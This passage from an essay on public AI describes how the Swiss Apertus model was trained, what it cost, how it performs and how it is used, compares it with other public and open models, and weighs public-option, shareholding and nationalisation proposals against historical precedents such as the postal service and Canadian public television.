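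The team also tried to stop Apertus from reproducing its training text word for word. Training adjusts a language model to get better at predicting the next token. The team skipped this adjustment for about one token in 50, always at the same places in a given passage, so that Apertus never learned the whole passage. To test this, the team planted 10,672 extracts from old books in the data, some up to 128 times. Apertus could reproduce only 22 nearly word for word. These were all from famous texts, such as Shakespeare and the Bible, which appear across the internet in slightly different layouts. The skipped tokens fell in different places in each layout, so Apertus could learn from one copy what it had missed in another.

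### What it cost

The final training run of the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). At full scale, each chip processed 723 tokens a second, so 15 trillion tokens would take about 5.8 million GPU-hours, close to the team's figure. The team's figure excludes breakdowns and time lost to early problems. Imanol Schlag, another of the project's leaders, told Sanders and Schneier that the total was perhaps 10 million hours with experiments included.

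Sanders and Schneier then assumed that renting such a chip costs between $6 and $10 an hour.

| | At $6 an hour | At $10 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final run, 6 million GPU-hours | $36 million | $60 million |
| Whole project, 10 million GPU-hours | $60 million | $100 million |

Their estimate of $36–100 million runs from the cheapest box to the most expensive. The price is the least certain part. A large customer might negotiate a discount, and at $3 per GPU-hour the final run would have cost only $18 million. Switzerland paid no rent because it already owned the supercomputer, but it gave up GPU-hours that other scientists could have used. The machine has 10,752 of these chips, which could supply about 94 million GPU-hours a year, so Apertus used roughly a tenth of its annual capacity.

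The estimate also leaves out salaries. About 20 researchers spent much of six months on the project, and about 80 other people contributed less. Their salaries probably came to a few million dollars, so computing was still the main expense.

All of this is very cheap by industry standards. Even the highest estimate is about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a day.

### A charter and 140 residents

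The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter, whose eleven articles draw on Swiss traditions such as direct democracy and privacy. One article requires that humans keep control of decisions and that the AI show no interest in gaining power.

To find out whether the public agreed, the team recruited 163 Swiss residents through a survey website and a university laboratory. About 140 of them passed an attention check. They read each article and said whether chatbots should follow it. About 91% of the replies were favourable, or about 97% with neutral answers excluded.

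Hernández-Cano and colleagues take this as a sign that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The evidence is weak because the sample was small and few people would object to articles about preventing harm or being polite. Asking what the model should do when two articles conflict would have been a harder test. The residents also ranked the articles, placing the one on facts and sound reasoning first and the one on collective decision-making near the bottom, even though the charter presents collective decision-making as a Swiss tradition.

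The team then took about 73,000 questions it considered controversial and trained Apertus to follow the charter when answering them. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was given the charter and scored possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they fitted it. Training then pushed Apertus towards the answers with high scores. A Chinese company's model therefore helped determine which answers counted as fitting the Swiss charter. Outsiders know this only because the team published its methods, which also let anyone who distrusts the choice repeat the training with a different scoring model.

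Decision-making is the least public part of Apertus. Its scientists work for public institutions, but Sanders and Schneier report that they don't want politicians to have a say in the project. This protects the model from ministers who could pressure the team to make it praise the government. It also gives Swiss citizens, who vote on national questions several times a year, less control over Apertus than they would have over a public water company. The team plans to let more people help revise the charter.

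### How well it performs

The team compared the first version of Apertus with other models that anyone can download. OLMo 2 comes from a non-profit institute and Llama from Meta. The figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General knowledge, in English | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Regional knowledge, in 44 languages | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
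| Mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Following instructions | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

Llama and Qwen did better than Apertus on every test, although they are about the same size and came out nine to twelve months earlier. But Apertus beat Llama at translating to and from Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, which has tens of thousands of speakers.

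The gap with the best commercial models was wider. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Federico Magnolfi of the Swiss company Artificialy estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the leading American models at launch. Artificialy builds products on Apertus, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap. The best open-weight models have recently been only about four months behind the frontier, so publishing a model's weights can't explain Apertus's lag.

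This is partly because Apertus skipped a stage of training in which a model practises on problems whose answers software can check. Most of the rival models went through this stage, which mainly improves mathematics and programming. The limits on data may also matter. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which runs Singapore's project, told Swissinfo that a truly open model can't use some data and performs less well as a result. The missing 8% of English text may include some of the best writing, since publishers have more reason to opt out than most people.

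Sanders and Schneier are more encouraging. They cite an analysis in which people preferred the model with clearly higher knowledge scores only 67% of the time, and infer that someone might prefer Apertus's answer to one from OpenAI's GPT-5 about a third of the time. That estimate is probably too high now, because OpenAI has since released better models. People who compare two short chats may also miss a mistake that would matter in a government office.

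Apertus is open, but it still reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems, Ibrahim (2025) reports in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*. Its openness does at least let researchers look for the cause in its training data.

The team released version 1.5 in July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), it accepts images, can reason before it answers and can take in four times as much text at once. persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026) reports that bilingual raters gave its translations from German into Sursilvan, a regional form of Romansh, 77.1 points out of 100, compared with 51.8 for the first version. Lia Rumantscha, an organisation that represents Romansh speakers, had supplied some of the training material. A company with a billion customers would have little reason to put this much work into a language with so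 few speakers.

### Downloads and actual use

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and by late October more than six million. Oleg Lavrovsky, who looks after the project's user community, knew of at least 70 organisations or projects that had used it and more than 100 models adapted from it.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much Apertus is used. The model has four million downloads, or about 57,000 for each of its 70 known uses. A test server that fetches a fresh copy every night adds 365 downloads a year even if nobody reads its output, while a government office can download the model once for all of its staff. People who chat with Apertus on a website don't download it at all. Lavrovsky's list of known uses is a better guide, but he can't know about every user, and the list doesn't measure how much each one uses the model.

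The Apertus team also can't see how its model is used on other people's computers, whereas OpenAI can learn from how people use ChatGPT. In September 2026, the team therefore arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

The best documented government use of Apertus is the translation of administrative documents in the canton of Ticino. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, Artificialy adapted the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version and trained it on Switzerland's own languages and others such as Romanian and Ukrainian. The migration office gains most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and can now translate them without sending them to an outside company.

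CSCS (2026) reports that Bajour, a small news outlet in Basel, built a tool on Apertus to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament. Its journalists can find what a politician has said on a subject and compare it with what the politician later did, work that used to take days.

Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, was less satisfied with Apertus. It tested the model in ZüriCityGPT, its tool for answering residents' questions about the city, and kept the first version out of its client work because it didn't seem ready. Liip found that version 1.5 gave more useful answers and was more likely to indicate when it lacked information. But the new version still trailed commercial models on Liip's most important criterion, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Not all errors came from the model alone. The tool got Zurich's population wrong partly because its search software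 had picked an out-of-date source.

### Spain, Singapore and a non-profit in Seattle

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA, which specialises in Spain's official languages, including Catalan and Basque. The first release, in January 2025, was not well received, and the centre released an improved version that December, trained to follow instructions. ALIA is the model most similar to Apertus, since a public body trained it on a public machine, but its smaller models seem to be weaker. In the Swiss team's tests, the centre's 7-billion-parameter Salamandra scored 52.4% on general knowledge, compared with 60.9% for the smaller version of Apertus.

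AI Singapore, a government programme, began developing SEA-LION in 2023 for the languages of Southeast Asia. It trained the first versions itself, on a small scale. For version 4, it mostly took open-weight models from Google and Alibaba and trained them further. This gave Singapore a stronger model for less money, but neither company discloses its training data. AI Singapore has since built one version of SEA-LION on Apertus. Teo says researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data a model was trained on, and that this is possible with very few models.

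The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its OLMo models along with their data and code. Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA provide its computing. OLMo 2 beat Apertus on English general knowledge with fewer than half the parameters, and OLMo 3 extended the lead. Apertus did better on regional knowledge across 44 languages.

| Project | Who is in charge | Who supplied most of the computing | Whose model it builds on |
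|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Public universities and a supercomputing centre | The Swiss public | Its own |
| ALIA | A public supercomputing centre | The Spanish public | Its own |
| SEA-LION, version 4 | A government programme | Google and Alibaba, which trained the original models | Google's and Alibaba's |
| OLMo | A non-profit institute | Google and NVIDIA | Its own |

OLMo has the best results of any of these four models that outsiders can inspect completely, and no government controls it. A project can therefore be very open without being public, while SEA-LION is public but not very open. Even Apertus depends on NVIDIA for the chips it runs on.

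### Who runs the model for everyone else

Few people can run the larger Apertus at home. Each of its 70 billion parameters normally takes two bytes, so the model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, several times what an ordinary laptop has. Swisscom offers it to business customers, and CSCS has started a service for Swiss academics.

Anyone else can use the Public AI Inference Utility, a website that describes itself as "public libraries for AI". (Inference means running a trained model to get answers.) People can chat with the smaller version there without logging in. The non-profit Metagov runs the service with money from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation.

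According to Sanders and Schneier, donors supply the computing. The donors include the Swiss supercomputing centre, national AI and computing programmes in Australia, Germany and Singapore, and two commercial cloud companies, Cudo and Amazon's AWS. This alternative to corporate AI therefore relies partly on corporations. With this many donors, the service could probably survive losing one. Growth is a harder problem, because each new user adds to the donors' costs. The Utility has said it will consider charging for use, selling subscriptions or showing advertisements. Advertisements would give it the same incentive as a commercial service to keep people chatting.

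### Which public tasks a weaker model can do

Many civic tasks don't need the best model available. State legislators replied to letters written by GPT-3 nearly as often as to letters written by people, and GPT-3 was weaker than Apertus. The Habermas Machine ran on a 2022 Google DeepMind model that, like Apertus, had 70 billion parameters. A model this capable should be able to help someone write to the council, or translate a form about school places.

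Whether somebody checks the result matters a great deal. In Ticino, an official who reads both languages can correct a bad translation before anyone acts on it. A resident who asks a city's chatbot about the deadline for an appeal usually can't tell that the answer is wrong. If the chatbot gets 10,000 questions a month, a weak model that makes a mistake in 5% of its answers would give 400 more wrong answers than a strong one that makes a mistake in 1%. This is why Liip puts so much weight on whether the sources support an answer. For such a service, a city might do better with a stronger model, or with a weak one that only shows people the official page.

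Apertus is also weak at work that takes many steps. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that version 1.5 still trails other open-weight models at carrying out a series of actions by itself. An agency would probably need a better model if it wanted AI to collect the documents for a disability claim, find what was missing and write to the applicant's doctor.

Having one of the strongest models matters most when an opponent has one. If a company's lawyers use the best available model to hide a loophole in a 400-page bill, a legislator's staff using a model two years older may miss it. Similarly, an attacker with a better model may find a flaw in a government's computers before the defenders do. A translated form, however, is just as useful whatever models other people have.

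## Whether public AI would spread political power

A public model can translate a form or help someone write to the council without changing who decides what the council does. The claim that it would also spread political power rests mostly on its being a *public option*, a publicly provided service that people may choose instead of a private one. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, an essay on Schneier's website, compares a publicly funded model to roads and the postal service. It argues that companies would have to match or beat such a model on price, quality and ethical practice. The public could also help decide questions that companies now settle in private, such as whether to train on copyrighted works and how to license AI for policing.

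The argument has four steps, each with its own condition:

1. A government offers everyone a model on published terms. It has to pay for staff, computing and new versions every year, because models go out of date quickly.
2. Enough people use the model, or could switch to it without much trouble. They have to know about it and find it good enough.
3. Companies improve their own prices or openness to keep those people. They have to expect a real loss if they don't.
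4. Citizens gain a say over a system they depend on. Someone has to give them a way to change what the model does.

If companies matched the public model, most people would have little reason to switch to it, so citizens would have a say over a model that few of them used.

### What companies do when a public rival opens

Chile tried a public option for medicines. Its three largest pharmacy chains had colluded on prices, and in 2015 a mayor opened a public pharmacy that was very popular. By the end of 2018, 146 of the country's 344 counties had one. The public pharmacies charged about a third of the private price for the same drugs, but customers had to travel more than twice as far, wait longer and choose from fewer products.

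Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of the Public Option*, compared places where these public pharmacies opened at different times, partly because of unexpected permit delays. Eighteen months after a public pharmacy opened, private pharmacies had lost about 4% of their sales. By the end of the study, private pharmacies had raised their prices by 1%, because the customers who cared most about price had left.

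A free public AI model could lead a private company to raise its price. Suppose a company has 100 customers, of whom half would pay up to $20 a month and half up to $30. Ignoring costs, it charges $20, because it earns $2,000 a month from all 100 customers at that price and would earn only $1,500 from 50 of them at $30. A free public model then attracts 40 of the customers who would not pay more than $20. The company could now earn $1,200 from the remaining 60 at $20, or $1,500 from 50 of them at $30, so it raises its price to $30.

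Chile's policy still saved money overall. Atal and colleagues estimate that a public pharmacy in every county would cut spending on drugs by 1.6%, slightly more than the policy would cost. They also note that most earlier studies of public competitors, such as state milk shops in Mexico, found that prices fell. The result in Chile probably depended on the public pharmacies being cheap but inconvenient. Apertus was about two years behind the leading American models at launch, so it seems more like those pharmacies than like a rival that could take a company's best customers.

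Price may not matter much to ordinary users, since the big companies already offer free versions of their chatbots. These companies have also competed for some time with free open-weight models that trail the frontier by only a few months. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, after DeepSeek's success, but it and Anthropic keep their best models closed. A public model that was further behind would probably put less pressure on them to release those models.

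To spread political power, public AI also has to be used. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, report that one of Meta's small Llama models had 6 million downloads a month in May 2025, while a similar-sized OLMo model from the non-profit Ai2 had 29,000. They argue that publishing a model does little for people who can't run it, and that governments should pay for hosting and improving open models as well as training them. Tan has a stake in this because he works for Metagov, the non-profit that runs the Public AI Inference Utility.

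Governments might have more success as customers of AI companies than as their competitors. If a health service refused to buy from any developer that disclosed less about its data than the Apertus team does, companies would have to disclose more or lose the contract, even if no patient had heard of Apertus. Companies would also find it harder to claim that such disclosure was impossible, because the Apertus team already does it.

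### Newspapers in the post

The early American postal service helped spread political information. Under a law of 1792, a newspaper could travel up to 100 miles for one cent and any distance for a cent and a half, while a letter cost between 6 and 25 cents. Printers could send copies to one another for free, so a small-town editor could reprint news from Washington. The historian Richard John, in *Spreading the News* (1995), estimates that by 1832 newspapers made up as much as 95% of the weight of the mail but brought in no more than about 15% of postal revenue. People who sent letters, many of them merchants, in effect subsidized the delivery of news about Congress to farmers.

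It is hard to say how much political influence farmers gained from this, because political parties were also paying for newspapers at the time and more men were getting the vote.

The Post Office carried newspapers, but private editors decided what to print in them, so a president who disliked the news could not change it by giving the postal service an order. This makes the Post Office a better precedent for public computing than for a single government chatbot, because universities, local papers and campaigners could run whatever model they liked on public computers.

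Officials could still refuse to deliver mail. In 1835, abolitionists in New York mailed thousands of anti-slavery papers to the South. A mob in Charleston, South Carolina, took a batch from the post office and burned it, and the postmaster general, Amos Kendall, let southern postmasters hold back later ones. The next year, Congress made it illegal for postmasters to detain mail, but many in the South kept doing it. The postal service was cheap and open to almost everyone, yet abolitionists, who were challenging the most powerful interest in the South, could not rely on it there.

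### Public television in Canada

Public broadcasting is closer to a public chatbot, because the broadcaster decides what people hear. Television reached Canada in 1952, and until 1958 the government allowed only one station in each local market, either public or private. Both kinds carried the public broadcaster's national programmes, but private stations also provided local news (Brock University, *Economics Professor Andrew Dickens Examines How Local TV News Shapes Political Engagement*, 2026).

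*From Couch to Poll* (Bühler and Dickens, 2024) used this policy to separate the effect of television from the effect of what it showed. Stations tended to open first near big cities, which might have differed politically from other places. The study therefore simulated 500 other orders in which the transmitters could have opened and calculated the average signal each district would have received. Whether a district's real signal was stronger or weaker than that average was largely due to chance.

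The final version of the study appeared in the Journal of Public Economics in 2026 as *National content and local political consequences*. Public television lowered turnout by 2.1 percentage points compared with districts without television, according to *National Content, Local Consequences*, a summary on a research network's blog. Private television made no measurable difference. Members of Parliament from districts with public television also spoke less about local matters and voted with their party more often. Public and private stations showed similar amounts of entertainment, so the likely reason is that viewers of public television learned less about their own district.

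According to the summary, the electoral advantage of incumbents also rose by about 11% in districts with public television. This is a relative increase, so an advantage of 10 percentage points of the vote would grow to about 11.1. The 2024 version found no advantage for incumbents from either kind of television, so this figure is less secure than the fall in turnout, which appears in both versions.

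Other research is more favorable to public broadcasters. In *Auntie Knows Best?* (2013), the political scientist Stuart Soroka and colleagues compared viewers in several countries and found that those who watched public news generally knew more about current affairs than similar people who watched commercial news. People who choose public news may simply be more curious, though the researchers tried to allow for such differences. The difference in knowledge varied by country and seemed to depend partly on the broadcaster's legal independence and how much of its funding was public.

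These findings are compatible, because someone can learn a great deal about national affairs and very little about their own representative. A national public model could have the same weakness if it gave good answers about the constitution but had no information about next week's council meeting. Paying local newspapers for their reporting would help provide that information.

### Engineers, chips and budgets

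Many critics doubt that a government could keep a good model running. *The government has no business in AI*, an article from the American free-market think tank Competitive Enterprise Institute, predicts that a government model would be "obsolete before it was finished". It cites Healthcare.gov, the insurance website that failed at its launch despite years of preparation. It also predicts that members of Congress would fight over whose district gets the data centres, making the centres slower and more expensive to build.

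Glenn Lockwood, who worked on government supercomputers before moving to the AI industry, makes a more technical case in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He was replying to a 2024 report from Vanderbilt University that called for public ownership at every level, including computing and models. Lockwood thinks staffing would be the biggest problem. A government would have to pay leading engineers more than the president earns, and many would still dislike working where decisions are slow and managers can do little about a bad colleague. He also asks what would happen to the computers when Congress failed to pass a budget. If a data centre that costs $1 billion a year stood idle for three weeks, the government would waste about $58 million.

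Apertus and ALIA show that public bodies can build a useful model, and Apertus needed only a small core team. But no public model yet matches the best commercial ones, so the critics are right about the frontier for now. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, Schneier and Sanders call Apertus "more than adequate for the vast majority of applications". That is plausible for translating and drafting, but less plausible for a legislator's staff whose opponents have a better model.

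Tan and colleagues accept that public projects can be inefficient and that special interests can take them over, but note that public institutions also produced GPS and the Hubble Space Telescope. They suggest supporting non-profits or sharing the work between countries, with CERN, the European physics laboratory, as one model. Sharing the work would spread the cost, and no single government could easily control the result, but citizens of any one country would also have less say over it.

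Public AI would still depend on private suppliers. Lockwood points out that chip designers all rely on the factories of TSMC, a Taiwanese company, so a government that designed its own chips would have to wait for the same factories. How much power this gives suppliers depends on what the public owns. If NVIDIA refused to sell Switzerland another supercomputer, its current one would keep working for years, whereas a service on rented or donated servers could lose them within weeks.

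Lockwood prefers partnerships, in which companies build and help to run machines for national laboratories. He doubted that a big technology company would ever withhold an important product because it disagreed with the government, and asked for an example. Anthropic came fairly close to doing so in 2026, when it refused to drop its last two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. A government that wants to avoid such disputes has a good reason to build its own AI, but citizens might want some of those disputes to happen.

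### Who steers a public model

If the Pentagon had owned a model as good as Claude, it would not have needed Anthropic's agreement to use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Whoever ran the public laboratory would have made that decision, and that person might have worked for the president. Public AI makes a government less dependent on companies, but whether this spreads power depends on what else restrains the government.

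The Apertus team keeps politicians out of the project, which also leaves Swiss voters with little say over it. Many supporters of public AI want more political direction than this. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir recommend in *Policy 101* that public AI have "proper political oversight and public participation". But political oversight usually means oversight by the party in power. In Germany, the republic controlled political news on the radio, and the Nazis inherited that control when they took power.

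Schneier and Sanders argue for public AI in Canada using a case that shows problems with both company and government control. OpenAI had flagged violent conversations between ChatGPT and a person who later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company overruled them. Schneier and Sanders think the public should decide how to handle such cases, not a company in secret. A reader of Schneier's blog asked whether a nationalised AI would then be secretly watching every resident. The monitoring would not have to be secret, but an agency that checked conversations for signs of violence would still be reading citizens' private thoughts for the state. Parliament could instead pass a law specifying when every company must call the police, without the government running a chatbot.

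Citizens and politicians could control different aspects of a public AI laboratory. Legislators could fix its budget for five years, so that a minister could not cut it after the model gave an unwelcome answer. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could decide, in public, which languages the model should serve and which police requests it should refuse. Scientists would train the model, and the law would forbid ministers to give instructions about how it discusses parties or elections. Some countries already govern broadcasters and central banks in much this way. A determined majority could repeal these rules, but would have to do so openly.

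Publishing the model gives some further protection. If a later government altered it to favour the ruling party, people who had downloaded the old version could compare the two and keep using the one they trusted. But most people would probably keep using the official website and see only the altered version.

### Sharing the income and sharing the control

Some proposals go further than a public option and would give the public partial or full ownership of the AI companies. Their supporters often want both a share of the money and a say over the technology, but a country can have either without the other. In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani ask who pays for AI, who controls it and who decides its purpose. They warn that unless the public controls AI and decides its purpose, public money will pay for capacity that others direct.

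In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the leading AI companies for a public fund, which would have voting shares and equal representation on their boards. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported the same week that President Trump was also considering government stakes. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman was floating the idea of a much smaller public stake, with leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to a public fund (cited in Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, 2026).

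At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, each person would get $5 a year. A 50% stake would pay each person $50 a year. The payments would give citizens no more influence over ChatGPT, and the government would gain none either if the shares carried no votes.

Shareholder votes would give the government some control but also a conflict of interest. Morin (2026), a newsletter writer, observes that the American government already reviews some new models before their release and buys AI from the companies that make them. If a safety review delayed a model and OpenAI's value fell by 2%, a fund that owned 5% of the company would lose $852 million, and one that owned half would lose $8.5 billion. The larger stake would give the government more power to insist on the delay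 but also a stronger financial reason to avoid it.

In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Schneier (2026) therefore oppose combining the two aims. They argue that a government with shares would be tempted to weaken regulation and suppress competition, and that Norway's stakes in oil companies have made it more reluctant to act on the climate. They would raise the money through taxes, such as one on data centres' energy use, and influence the technology through a public option. A tax also carries a milder version of the same temptation, since a government that relies on revenue from data centres will want more of them.

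Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, are more hopeful about government shareholding, citing companies such as Volkswagen, where public ownership has limited the movement of jobs abroad. But the German state of Lower Saxony, which has seats on Volkswagen's board, did not stop the company from cheating on emissions tests. State shareholders may be better at protecting local jobs, which workers and voters can see, than at catching misconduct that would be expensive to admit. Wilkins and Tucker also criticize the Trump administration for taking about 10% of the chipmaker Intel with little public debate. That purchase gives little reason to expect that citizens will control what their government owns.

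| Proposal | Income for the public | Say over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on data centres' energy | Tax revenue | None by itself |
| 5% of the companies | Small | Little, or none without votes |
| 50% of the companies | Larger | Votes and board seats, which the government would hold |
| Public option | None | Over the public model only |
| Nationalised companies | All profits and losses | Over the companies' models, through the government |

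Nationalisation would give government both the income from AI companies and full control of them. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes this only if the two companies fail financially. The companies' research operations would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. Local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities, with rules on what they could charge. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), by the journalist Spencer Ackerman, goes further. It calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own, and supports nationalisation regardless of how the companies fare in the markets.

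Investors have not rejected Anthropic so far. The Associated Press reported in November that Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest on record. A later crash could still make the proposal relevant, and a failing company would be cheaper to buy. But Schneier and Sanders expect failure partly because rivals give away models that are nearly as good. If that is the reason, owning the two companies would give the public control over only a small part of the AI that people use. If the companies were instead far ahead of everyone else, nationalisation would bring much more control, and the president could gain a dangerous advantage over any opponent. Each company can now refuse a government order, but after nationalisation the government would be giving orders to companies it owned. Congress would need to write limits on military and police use into law before the purchase, while it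 still had bargaining power.

*A Public Agenda for AI* (2026) summarises the columnist Ezra Klein's broader agenda. Klein wants a publicly controlled frontier model, cheaper computing for universities and public agencies, new public datasets, guaranteed government purchases of AI that solves public problems, and AI that helps people deal with government services. The frontier model would be by far the hardest part, since the computing for Apertus cost no more than Anthropic now spends in about a day.

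The other items don't need a frontier model, and a country could start on them now. Cheaper computing would let a university check a company's claims about its product, or let a local newspaper search years of council records. Help with government services is also useful, but someone who uses it to claim a benefit gets what the law already promises them. To gain political power, they would also need to find out before the vote that the council plans to cut that benefit, and who else objects.
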